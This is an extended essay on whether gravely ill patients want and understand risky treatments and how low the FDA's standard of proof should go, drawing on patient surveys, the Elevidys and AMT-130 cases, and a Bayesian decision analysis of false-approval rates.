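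Peasgood and colleagues also suggest that a patient might choose the gamble to avoid wondering later what might have been, or because she hopes that someone will discover a cure if she lives another four years. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, found that 99 management students distorted probabilities when they chose between lifespans. The students also valued lost years in a way that makes gambling attractive when every option is a loss. A dying patient may see all her options as losses if she compares them with the long life she had expected.

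Later studies found a weaker or more selective preference for long shots. In a replication that Peasgood and colleagues describe, over 60% of patients with advanced lung cancer or melanoma preferred the uncertain treatment, but oncologists preferred to prescribe the certain one. In *Quantifying Value of Hope*, Reed, Yang and colleagues asked 200 cancer patients and survivors to choose between treatments with different chances of living ten years. Respondents liked a 5% or 10% chance but disliked a 20% chance that came with an 80% chance of dying sooner, especially when the expected survival was only two years.

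Simple arithmetic may explain why. If average survival stays at two years, a 10% chance of ten years leaves the other patients with about 13 months each. A 20% chance of ten years accounts for the entire average, leaving the others with no time at all. Reed's participants apparently wanted some chance of a long life but would not give up nearly all their remaining time for it. That would make sense if the last months are worth more to people than the simple formula implies.

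### Hope and false beliefs

These choices might reflect false beliefs rather than a considered appetite for risk. Diane Meier, who directed a center for palliative care, told Healio that patients who properly understand the risks rarely take the hopeful gamble. She called hope based on illusion "a form of irrationality". She also complained that the study by Lakdawalla and colleagues ignored quality of life and that a drug company had paid for it. Bristol-Myers Squibb, the company in question, also employed two of the study's authors. Its involvement is a good reason to want independent replications, but it doesn't show that the patients were confused.

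A patient who hopes to benefit from a trial hasn't necessarily misunderstood it. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials*, a review of interviews with patients in early cancer trials, found that they generally accepted that the trial was not expected to treat them and still hoped that it would. Some compared the trial to a lottery, which people hope to win without expecting to. The studies in the review had mixed findings on how well patients understood the trials they had joined.

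Sandman, Henriksson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* that patients may also care more about a cure than about hope. They imagine a treatment that works for 25 patients in 100, and a new test that shows in advance which 25. If hope were valuable in itself, the test would make things worse in one respect by ending the uncertainty that hope requires, a conclusion they find strange.

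Some survey results fit their suggestion. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* asked people about a treatment with side effects and a 1% chance of longer survival, and 24% of patients would take it, compared with 10% of healthy people and 7% of physicians. It cites an earlier study in which 53% of patients would accept an aggressive treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, compared with 19% of a comparison group. The two studies asked different people, so their results are only roughly comparable. In both, patients were more willing than others to accept treatment for a small chance of benefit, but about three-quarters of patients in the melanoma study would still refuse it.

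Someone with a reasonable threshold can still make a bad choice if she is wrong about the odds. The woman with half a year left needs at least a 2.5% chance of success to justify risking immediate death. If she believes the chance is 10% when it is really 1%, she gives up six months for an average of about ten weeks. Better information would correct that mistake without making her less willing to take risks. A second woman might know the chance is 1% and take the treatment anyway, because a small chance of 20 more years matters more to her than six months she is sure of. Both women make the same choice, so their doctor would have to ask each of them what she thinks the odds are to learn which one is mistaken.

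## Do dying patients want these risks, and do they understand them?

The argument from dying patients assumes that gravely ill people want to take large risks and know what they are accepting. Many patients want a harsh treatment if it offers some chance of a cure, but far fewer want one that offers only a few more months. Patients often understand the odds poorly, although some who give wildly optimistic estimates know what their doctors have told them.

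### What patients will accept, and for what

Maurice Slevin and colleagues (1990) asked people with cancer, doctors, nurses and members of the public for the smallest chance of benefit that would make harsh chemotherapy worth having. In this study, mentioned earlier, about half of the patients but few people in a comparison group would accept the treatment for a 1% chance of a cure. Most of the doctors and nurses would also have refused it at those odds. Healthy people may be bad at predicting what they would accept if they were ill. Some of the patients may also have been defending a treatment they had already decided to have.

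Patients are more selective about treatment when it can't cure them. *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (1998) reports interviews with 81 people who had already had chemotherapy for that disease. The interviewers described a patient who would live four months without treatment and asked how much extra life would make the side effects worthwhile. The median answer was 4.5 extra months for mild side effects and nine for severe ones, the latter more than tripling the patient's survival. Only 22% chose chemotherapy over supportive care for three extra months, but 68% chose it if it relieved symptoms without prolonging life.

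These results fit together if patients care far more about a cure than about average survival. A 1% chance of 20 more years adds about ten weeks of life on average, less than the three months that most of the lung cancer patients turned down. The two studies asked different people about different treatments, so the comparison is rough. But *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where patients would take a toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure but refuse it for a substantial gain in life expectancy with no chance of a cure.

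Other researchers have asked directly about the risk of dying from the treatment. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease, mostly affecting boys, in which the muscles waste away until the heart or lungs fail. In *Patients’ and caregivers’ maximum acceptable risk of death for non-curative gene therapy*, Peay, Fischer and colleagues (2021) described a gene therapy that would slow the disease for ten years without curing it, and asked for the highest risk of death people would accept to get it. According to Institut de Myologie's *Is the risk-taking inherent in DMD gene therapy acceptable to patients?*, 285 caregivers and 35 patients answered, and both groups accepted more risk for later stages of the disease, as the threshold formula predicts.

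The risks they accepted were sometimes small. When Peay, Fischer and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 263 people, the lowest average for any stage was 2.4%. In the interviews reported in *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, 7 of 17 parents found even a 1% risk of death highly worrying or unacceptable. These parents tended to have younger children, who had more good years to lose. Some also felt unlucky because they had already had one rare misfortune. "When you're the one percent, it's not a good feeling", one said, though this parent thought the family would still take the risk because the disease is so brutal.

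People with ALS also care about safety, despite their short life expectancy. *Real-World Treatment Preferences Among People Living with ALS* gives interim results from 48 patients and four caregivers who chose between hypothetical drugs. A drug's effect on survival had a relative importance of 19.8 and its side effects 18.5. Such scores depend on the range of drugs on offer, so they don't prove that patients care equally about the two. Still, among respondents who had stopped taking an ALS drug, 29% gave side effects as a reason. In its guidance on ALS drugs, the FDA says it will consider patients' tolerance for risk. If it asks patients about this, some will say they want a safer drug.

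### Patients with little time still value it

Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) tested something close to the popular belief that dying people have nothing left to lose. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, they asked 414 patients how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. Although fewer than a third called their quality of life excellent or very good, 69% would give up no more than one month. Another 6% would accept two weeks or less of excellent health in place of the whole year.

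Most of these patients were old but not necessarily dying. *Health values of the seriously ill* reports similar results for 1,438 hospital patients who had about a 50% chance of dying within six months. More than a third would not trade away any time, while 9% would trade nearly all of it. The research organization One Health Trust (2010) also found that people with cancer or chronic heart or lung disease would pay at least as much as others to reduce their risk of death.

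None of this shows that such patients would refuse a gamble. Tsevat and colleagues asked patients about a guaranteed trade of time for better health, and those least willing to give up time were also more likely to want resuscitation and other measures to extend life. Someone who badly wants to live may refuse to give up a month for comfort and still risk that month for a cure. But the answers do show that patients who risk their last months are risking something valuable.

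In both studies, the relatives who would make decisions for the patients often overestimated how much time the patients would give up. For patients over 80, one surrogate in five was off by at least three months in twelve. Slevin's healthy respondents may have made a related mistake if they assumed that prolonging life with cancer was not worth much suffering. Outsiders who speak for the dying, whether to protect them or to demand more risk on their behalf, should therefore be cautious about claiming to know what dying patients want.

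### How much people in the same position differ

In the lung cancer interviews, everyone considered the same imaginary patient with four months to live. Several would have accepted chemotherapy for one extra week, while others would have refused it even for 24 extra months. Differences in prognosis can't explain this gap.

A more recent study found that patients differ in whether they would accept any added risk of death. Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, surveyed 176 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that usually comes back after treatment. CAR-T, which uses a patient's own re-engineered immune cells, can give a long period without further treatment but brings serious risks in the first months. Respondents chose between hypothetical treatments for a newly diagnosed friend much like themselves. About 65%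 were willing to trade risk against benefit, and they would accept up to an 8% chance of death from the treatment for two more years without a relapse. Another 28% would accept no added risk of death for any benefit on offer. The remaining 7% seemed to answer at random.

The share of cautious patients is uncertain. An earlier version of the researchers' statistical model put 53% of respondents in a group that paid attention only to the risk of death. Some of them may have picked the safer treatment every time to avoid a tiring comparison. Only 17% of the patients invited opened the survey, and people may choose differently for a friend than for themselves. But under either version of the model, at least a large minority of respondents were almost entirely unwilling to take this risk.

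Doctors can't easily tell the bold patients from the cautious ones. Tsevat and colleagues found few medical or demographic facts that predicted how much time a patient would trade. In both hospital studies, the patients who survived had also become less willing to give up time when researchers asked them again months later.

### What patients believe about their treatment

Weeks and colleagues surveyed 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread when doctors found it. Chemotherapy could extend their lives by weeks or months and relieve symptoms, but it could not cure them. Interviewers asked the patients how likely a cure had seemed after they talked with their doctors. The correct answer was "not at all likely", but 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer gave a different answer.

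This test is strict because it counts "a little likely" and "don't know" as mistakes, and some patients may have known the truth but been unwilling to tell an interviewer. The strictness is justified, though, because the difference between a tiny chance of a cure and no chance could determine whether many patients choose chemotherapy.

Patients who rated their doctors' communication most highly were more likely to hold the mistaken belief. Among those with lung cancer, 74% of patients who gave a perfect score held it, compared with 61% of those who gave the lowest scores. Perhaps patients like doctors who leave room for hope, or hopeful people rate everyone kindly. Weeks and colleagues had no record of what the doctors had told patients. But a regulator who relied on patients' satisfaction to check their understanding would probably be misled.

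Patients in early trials can also mistake research for ordinary care. In a phase 1 trial, the research plan determines much of a participant's treatment. A participant who thinks her doctors designed the treatment around her own needs has what ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Overestimating the chance of benefit, or underestimating the risk, is a separate error called therapeutic misestimation. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* reports the view of two ethicists, Horng and Grady, that the misconception is always a moral problem, while the importance of a misestimate depends on its size and on the person. For example, underestimating the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips is a graver mistake for a violinist than for most people.

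Patients in cancer trials can badly misestimate their chance of benefit. Sulmasy, Astrow and colleagues (2010), in *The culture of faith and hope*, interviewed 45 patients in phase 1 or 2 trials. The patients' median estimate of their own chance of benefit ran from 50% to 80%, depending on how the question was worded. Yet many said they had been told that few patients would benefit. They explained their estimates by talking about hope, faith and fighting the disease, which suggests that a patient can give a high estimate to express determination not to give up.

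That charitable interpretation has limits, because some of the patients thought that positive thinking would improve their chances, which is a belief about the odds and probably false. *Dispositional optimism and therapeutic expectations in early-phase oncology trials* (2016) distinguishes general optimism about life from unrealistic optimism about the trial itself. Only unrealistic optimism was independently associated with the therapeutic misconception. So a hopeful patient may or may not be confused, and her doctor can't tell which from her estimate alone.

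### What phase 1 cancer trials deliver

*Expansion cohorts in phase 1 oncology trials* (Herrero Colomina, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the latest large review, covers 479 trials published from 2019 to 2023. On average, tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 20% of patients with solid tumours and 47% of those with blood cancers. These rates are much higher than the old reputation of phase 1 trials would suggest, but they come mainly from expansion cohorts, the extra patients who join once researchers have chosen a dose. Patients who join earlier may get a dose too low to help. More than a third of the trials also admitted only patients with particular biological markers, often a mutation the drug was meant to target.

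Other reviews give lower figures. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) covers 13,847 patients in trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019. The response rate was 12% overall, rising from 10% in the earliest years to 18% in the latest, but it was under 4% in trials of a single drug. *Revisiting Risk and Benefit in Early Oncology Trials* (Mackley, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) found a rate of 6% for targeted drugs given alone. A patient considering one new drug by itself probably faces odds closer to these last two figures than to 20%. A response also doesn't guarantee a longer life, and only 2.7% of the patients in the Chihara review had a complete response.

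The risk of dying from the treatment was small. Chihara and colleagues attributed 93 deaths to it, or 0.7% of patients, although 8% died of any cause during the trials. Mackley and colleagues found a treatment death rate that rounded to zero, but 13% of patients had severe side effects.

Patients can therefore reasonably hope to benefit from such a trial. Markman (2008) argued this in *Further evidence of clinical benefit*, where he complained that critics were relying on outdated response rates. But it is not reasonable for patients to expect a benefit, because even the best recent figure for solid tumours is less than half the lowest median estimate that Sulmasy's patients gave.

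There is little evidence that real patients would accept an extreme risk of immediate death, partly because death rates in these trials are low. A patient who joins one accepts side effects, lost time and roughly a 1% chance that the treatment will kill her. The threshold formula implies that she might rationally accept a far higher chance of death for a cure, but her decision to join is not evidence that she would. The survey of myeloma patients does not show this either, because it offered no risk above 10%.

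### Does desperation undermine consent?

Weeks and colleagues suggest that patients who don't understand that chemotherapy cannot cure them may not have given true informed consent. Some ethicists have the same worry about early trials. Others think hope of benefit is an understandable response to a terrible situation, and that it is paternalistic to override a patient's choice because she is desperate. *More than one and less than many* describes this as a continuing dispute in research on early trials.

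"Desperate" can describe a person's situation or her state of mind. A desperate situation, in which all her options are bad, does not by itself undermine her consent. A woman with a burst appendix agrees to surgery because she will probably die without it, and nobody thinks that this makes her consent invalid. A dying patient with one unproven drug left is in a similar position, and taking the drug away would remove an option without making her any freer.

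A desperate state of mind is more troubling because it may lead a patient to false beliefs. Even then, the natural remedy is to correct the belief before forbidding the treatment. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, a randomized experiment with hypothetical trials. Participants who were given the scientific reasons for the way trials work showed less of the misconception than those who got the usual information, but they were not significantly less willing to join. People facing a real trial and a fatal disease may be harder to persuade, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that willingness always rests on confusion.

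A false belief in a cure can lead patients to choose treatment that they would otherwise refuse. All 81 patients in the lung cancer interviews had previously had chemotherapy, and most would not choose it for the three months of extra life that it was likely to bring. The researchers suggest that some had not received the treatment they would have chosen if fully informed. Correcting the false belief would not have been paternalistic, because it would have helped these patients get what they wanted. The charge of paternalism is stronger against a doctor who turns away a patient who knows that her chance is 1% and wants to take it.

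People who fear that desperation undermines consent tend to favor outside limits: a minimum of evidence about the drug, a board that can reject excessive risks, and an independent person to obtain consent. Those who fear paternalism would give the patient the odds and let her decide. Both groups have reason to want a check on her understanding. Someone outside the trial could ask her to explain in her own words how likely a cure is and what she might lose, and ask again later in case her mind has changed. The 2018 Right to Try Act falls well short of this standard because it requires written consent without defining it.

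Some outside limits are justified even for patients who fully understand what they have been told, because nobody can give them reliable odds for a drug that researchers have hardly studied. Children need further protection. Young patients in the interviews for *Preferences for gene therapy in Duchenne muscular dystrophy* asked few questions, and the researchers warn that this may reflect shyness or the disease's effects on thinking rather than full understanding. Some parents in the earlier Duchenne interviews wanted to wait until their child could help decide.

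Within those limits, the differences between patients are a reason to let each one choose. Capping risk at what the typical patient wants would frustrate patients willing to take more, while a rule that pushed everyone towards long-shot treatments would harm the cautious. Allowing patients to take an unproven drug suits both groups, because those who don't want the risk can refuse it.

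## How low should the standard of proof go for a whole group of patients?

A patient who asks for an unproven drug decides only for herself, but the FDA has to set one standard of proof for everyone with the disease, whether they are cautious or willing to take risks. Once it approves a drug, any doctor can prescribe it, insurers will usually pay for it, and patients will assume that somebody has checked that it works. A cautious patient can still refuse the drug, but she can't get the better evidence that a stricter regulator would have demanded.

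The FDA often chooses a lower standard of proof for serious illnesses. Under accelerated approval, a company may sell a drug on evidence that only predicts a benefit. That evidence is usually the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about, such as longer life. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial to show whether the drug helps, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

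### How AIDS changed the rules

In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters outside Washington. Only one HIV drug was on the market, and many of the protesters expected to die before the next one arrived. Researchers could shorten the wait by counting CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys, instead of counting deaths. The FDA approved a second drug in 1991, largely because of its effect on CD4 counts. In December 1992 it issued regulations that allowed the same approach for other serious illnesses.

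CD4 counts soon proved an unreliable guide. Concorde, a large European trial, gave AZT, the first HIV drug, to some people before they had symptoms and to others only once they fell ill. Early treatment kept CD4 counts higher but did not significantly lengthen life. A drug can change a marker without changing the course of the disease, or do harm elsewhere that cancels the gain. Torcetrapib, the heart drug mentioned earlier, raised "good" cholesterol but still failed.

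By 1994 the activists disagreed. The Treatment Action Group, founded by veterans of the earlier protests, urged the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs, before a larger trial had shown what it did for patients. Other activists were furious that anyone would keep a drug from dying people. The FDA granted accelerated approval in December 1995. The case for early approval looks better in hindsight, because combinations that included drugs of this class soon cut AIDS deaths steeply, although saquinavir itself was weak in its first form. But well-informed people with the same fatal disease had wanted different standards of proof.

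### Making companies finish the proof

A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 278 applications that had received accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials were unfinished for 104 of them, and about a third of those had missed a planned completion date. Removing a drug could also take years. The confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

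Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must report on their progress twice a year, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing approvals. It first used that procedure in February 2024 to withdraw the myeloma drug Pepaxto, three years after approving it. Patients who took Pepaxto in the confirmatory trial had lived no longer than those on the comparison drug, and possibly not as long.

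Withdrawing a drug's approval can divide patients as much as granting it. At a hearing in 2011, women with breast cancer pleaded with the FDA to keep Avastin approved for their disease because they believed it was keeping them alive. Later trials had not shown that it lengthened life, and the FDA withdrew its approval for that use. Some of the women may have been right about their own cases, since a few patients can do very well on a drug even when the average patient does not, but nobody knew how to identify those patients in advance.

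### How often do these drugs turn out to help?

The best recent evidence on cancer drugs comes from *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024). It examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer life or better quality of life for 20 (43%), but the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

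The FDA could convert more drug uses to regular approval than had been shown to help patients because it often accepted another surrogate measure, such as the time before a tumour starts growing again, as confirmation. This is a weakness because if a company can confirm one surrogate with another, patients may never find out whether the drug lets them live longer.

The other 57% were not necessarily useless. Some trials had not finished, and others were not designed to measure survival. Patients in a comparison group may also switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which can hide a survival benefit. But a drug counts as a success in this study even if it adds only a few weeks of life. An earlier review by Gyawali and colleagues (2019) used a narrower test. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 (20%) of the 93 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval since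 1992.

A dying patient might welcome a drug with a 43% chance of a benefit that researchers can later prove, but less so if the benefit is likely to be small and the side effects are certain. So whether the FDA has set its standard too low depends not just on the success rate, but also on how much patients lose by taking a useless drug and by waiting for a good one.

### Elevidys and the failed confirmation

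Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the fatal muscle-wasting disease. Boys with Duchenne cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. A single infusion of Elevidys carries instructions for a shortened version, micro-dystrophin, into their cells. In June 2023 the FDA granted Elevidys accelerated approval for children aged four and five who could still walk. According to the FDA's later review, the surrogate was the amount of micro-dystrophin in the patients' muscles 12 weeks after treatment.

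The confirmatory trial compared Elevidys with a placebo and scored the boys' ability to move after a year. Elevidys did not significantly improve the score. BioPharma Dive reported that this was the second time the therapy had missed its main goal in a placebo-controlled trial. The boys were making the new protein, but the trials had not shown that it helped them move.

The FDA still broadened its approval of Elevidys in June 2024, granting traditional approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not, according to AJMC's *FDA Grants 2 Approvals to Delandistrogene Moxeparvovec for DMD* (2024). Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA center that regulates gene therapies, had overruled his reviewers to grant the drug's original approval and overruled them again to broaden it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called it disturbing that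 the agency's review recorded him overriding its staff.

Marks relied on a wider range of evidence than the main score, as MedCity News' *FDA Approves Sarepta Gene Therapy* reported. Some secondary measures favored the therapy, including how quickly boys could get up from the floor. But researchers who look at many measures will often find a few good results by chance, which is why they name the main one in advance. Secondary results are therefore weak grounds for counting a failed trial as confirmation, though they are a good reason to run another.

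Two boys who could no longer walk later died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Both had needed hospital care within two months of the infusion. In June 2025 Sarepta, the manufacturer, stopped supplying the drug to patients who cannot walk. That November the FDA removed them from the approved use, added its most prominent safety warning and ordered a study of liver injury in about 200 patients. In a separate safety notice, the FDA (2025) confirmed that Elevidys remains approved for patients aged four and over who can walk.

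The deaths don't prove that every family would have refused. But the therapy in the surveys by Peay and colleagues was sure to slow the disease, while nobody had shown that Elevidys did anything comparable for boys who could not walk. Their families had the weakest evidence of benefit and, as it turned out, the boys faced a risk of death. Withdrawal protects only future patients, since doctors can't remove a gene therapy from a child's body.

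Families and doctors can still be more cautious than the regulator, because approval doesn't oblige anyone to take a drug. Sales of Elevidys were falling by July 2026 (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*), though the narrower approval and new competitors may explain part of that decline.

### AMT-130 and the missing control group

AMT-130, the Huntington's therapy that Rachel Reising wants, has almost the opposite weakness. Its main score combines movement, thinking and everyday functioning, which are much closer to what patients care about than the amount of a protein in their muscles, but its comparison group is a problem. Some patients who had the sham operation received the real therapy after about a year, so the longer-term results depend on a comparison with untreated people in Enroll-HD, a large observational study of Huntington's.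 Statisticians can match the two groups on known characteristics, but people who volunteer for experimental brain surgery may differ from other patients in ways that no database records.

In September 2025 uniQure reported that Huntington's patients on the high dose of AMT-130 had declined much more slowly over three years than similar untreated people. Families saw the first treatment that might slow the disease. But that autumn the company announced that the FDA no longer regarded the comparison as adequate main evidence. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* recounts how the Huntington's community rallied behind an application for approval. In June 2026 the FDA reversed its position and agreed that three-year results from 12 high-dose patients could be the main basis for an application.

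In the next results, after four years, the 12 patients had declined 44% less than the untreated group, but a difference at least that large would arise about 14% of the time if the therapy did nothing. uniQure (2026) blames the data on untreated people, 53% of which were missing by the fourth year. Those who had dropped out had been getting worse faster than those who remained, which would make the untreated group look healthier than it was and hide part of the therapy's benefit. With an older version of the database, the estimated slowing rose to 54%.

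The explanation is plausible, but the company ran the analysis with the older data after seeing the disappointing result. The comparison is also fragile if a change of database can move the estimate by ten points. As further evidence, uniQure notes that patients on the high dose did better than those on the low dose. But the low-dose patients declined by 1.94 points on the main score, compared with 1.61 for the untreated people matched to the high-dose group. The low dose may do nothing, or the small groups may have differed from the start. The result for everyday functioning was more encouraging, with decline slowed by 61% at four years. Five high-dose patients had serious inflammation of the nervous system, and all recovered.

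uniQure is preparing a confirmatory trial in about 200 people, two-thirds of whom will receive AMT-130. The others will get ordinary care, and researchers will compare everyday functioning over three years, according to HDBuzz. That will be far better evidence than the company has now. It will still have a flaw, because participants will know whether they had the surgery, and that knowledge can influence how well they think they are coping.

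Reising could lose several good years if the FDA waits for that trial and AMT-130 works. If the FDA approves it now and it doesn't work, other patients will have had brain surgery for nothing. So both sides of the dispute can claim to be protecting people with Huntington's.

### Calculating the right standard

The outcome of both cases depended partly on who held office. Marks overruled his staff on Elevidys. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who had run Marks's old center, both left before the reversal on AMT-130. Bell reported that some analysts took the reversal as a sign that the new leaders might be more flexible. Patients can fairly object if the amount of proof required for their treatments depends on which officials are in charge instead of on the disease.

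In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) proposed calculating a separate standard of proof for each disease. They start with the false-approval rate, the chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. Researchers usually hold this to 2.5%, whether the drug is for pancreatic cancer or mild anaemia. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the convention came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product matters far less than rejecting a drug that would have saved lives.

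Accelerated approval does not solve this problem, because it relaxes what companies have to measure. They can measure a surrogate, but the FDA's published descriptions of the program don't mention a looser statistical limit. A trial can show with near certainty that a drug shrinks tumours and still leave it unclear whether patients live longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo keep the measure fixed and ask how certain the result needs to be.

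Their method, Bayesian decision analysis, chooses the trial that does the least expected harm to patients. It uses the following inputs:

- **The chance that the drug works.** They set this at 50% before the trial starts. A drug that fails has no benefit and causes side effects.
- **The harm of approving a bad drug.** They estimate this at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death, from American data on the harm done by medical treatment.
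- **The harm of rejecting a good drug.** They set this equal to the severity of the disease, which they calculate from deaths and disability among people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
- **The harm done by the trial itself.** A bad drug injures the volunteers who take it, and a longer trial of a good drug keeps everyone else waiting.

For every possible trial size and pass mark, they multiply each harm by its probability and add the results. Then they pick the size and pass mark with the lowest total. They do this for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

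| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5% limit was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, including breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the 2.5% limit and found that a typical trial using it would suit a mild disease, with a severity of 0.02, affecting about 17,500 Americans.

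The version they published with Leah Isakov in 2019 gave ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The main conclusion therefore held, but the single figure of 27.9% is more precise than the method justifies.

### A worked example

As a simplified example, suppose that half of all candidate drugs work and that a trial gives each drug a score, z. Useless drugs score 0 on average and good drugs score 2.8, both with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between these averages, 2.8, is the standardized effect, d. Because the scores overlap, any cutoff will let some useless drugs through and reject some good ones.

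Let c1 be the harm of approving a bad drug and c2 the harm of missing a good one. The regulator should approve a drug when the expected harm of rejecting it is greater than the expected harm of approving it. With even prior odds, this is true when the score is more than c1/c2 times as likely to come from a good drug as from a bad one. For these bell-shaped curves, that ratio of likelihoods is e^(dz − d²/2). Setting it equal to c1/c2 and solving for z gives the best cutoff:

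z = d/2 − ln(c2/c1)/d

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the averages, at 1.4. If missing a good drug is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the cutoff falls to 0.58.

| Harm of missing a good drug, relative to approving a bad one | Cutoff | Bad drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as great | 0.58 | 28% | 1.3% |
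| Equal | 1.40 | 8% | 8% |
| About one-fifth as great (the usual standard) | 1.96 | 2.5% | 20% |
| One-tenth as great | 2.22 | 1.3% | 28% |

A regulator who uses the 2.5% limit in this example acts as if approving a bad drug were almost five times as bad as missing a good one. That may be right for a minor complaint, but it is a serious mistake for a disease where missing a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a bad one. Among 1,000 candidate drugs, the 2.5% limit would approve about 13 bad ones and reject 100 good ones, while the lower standard would approve about 141 bad ones and reject only 7 good ones. If each bad approval counts as one unit of harm and each missed drug as ten, the lower standard reduces the total from about 1,000 units to about 200.

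The example closely matches the full result for pancreatic cancer, which has a harm ratio of about ten and a trial with d = 2.83. For prostate cancer, the ratio of 0.7 would give a false-approval rate of about 6% here, compared with 1.2% in the full analysis, because the full analysis uses a larger trial. A larger trial can reduce both kinds of error, and it is worth the wait because prostate cancer affects millions of men and usually progresses slowly. Much of the strictness for milder diseases therefore comes from collecting more data rather than from greater fear of bad drugs.

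### How much depends on the inputs?

The best false-approval rate depends heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. In the worked example, it falls from 28% at even odds to about 9% if only one candidate in ten works, even when missing a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one. If a regulator kept the 28% rate, about three-quarters of the drugs it approved would be useless. Even odds are a reasonable assumption for a drug that has done well in earlier trials, but far too optimistic for most drugs entering phase 1.

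A lenient standard could also lower those odds. If companies know that a useless drug has a 28% chance of approval, they may run more trials of drugs they don't believe in. The regulator would then need to tighten the standard again or limit how long companies can profit from a lucky result.

Another generous assumption is that the loss from missing a drug equals the whole burden of the disease. That is reasonable for a cure, but most new cancer drugs extend life by months. If a drug for pancreatic cancer relieved only a tenth of the burden, the harm ratio would fall from ten to about one, and the best false-approval rate in the worked example would fall from 28% to 8%. A looser standard for possible cures than for drugs that add months fits what many patients prefer, which is a chance of a cure over a few extra months.

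A 2017 application of the method to cancer used more realistic inputs. It assumed that each drug had a 35% chance of working and that an effective one would lengthen the remaining life of patients with advanced cancer by about 30%. The best false-approval rate for advanced pancreatic cancer was still 26.6%, partly because there are few such patients and many would die before a long trial ended. For advanced brain cancer, the best rate was 48%, but only 19% if the drug was assumed to have a 20% chance of working. The case for a standard looser than 2.5% is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular number.

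The same analysis examined ten real cancer trials and recommended a looser limit on false approvals than 2.5% in seven of them. For glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, it recommended a trial of 104 patients with a false-approval rate of 47.5%, whereas the actual trial had 400 patients and a limit of 5%. If each drug had a 35% chance of working, about half of the drugs approved this way would be useless. By that standard, the record of accelerated approval in cancer is not obviously a failure, at least for the deadliest cancers. But the analysis also recommended that such approvals expire unless later data confirm the benefit, and accelerated approval has often been weak on that point.

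Another limit of the method is that a lower cutoff doesn't correct a biased comparison. AMT-130's four-year result would pass the statistical test that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend for pancreatic cancer. But their calculation deals with chance in a randomized trial, and the main doubt about AMT-130 is whether the treated and untreated groups were alike to begin with.

### One standard for different patients

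The right standard also depends on which patients the regulator groups together. In the 2017 analysis, the recommended false-approval rate was 20.4% for a trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread and stopped responding to hormone treatment, but 0.9% for one of the trials in men with early disease. A single standard for prostate cancer would be too strict for the first group and too lenient for the second. Regulators can reduce this problem by approving a drug for only one stage of a disease, as the FDA did with Elevidys, but they need separate evidence for each stage.

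Dividing patients by stage still leaves bold and cautious people in the same group. Suppose half of a group thinks missing a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a bad one, and the other half thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. The first half would want a false-approval rate of 28%, and the second half would want 8%. If a bad drug harms all of them equally, a rate of 21% minimizes their total expected harm. This is closer to the bold patients' preferred rate because they lose more when a good drug is missed.

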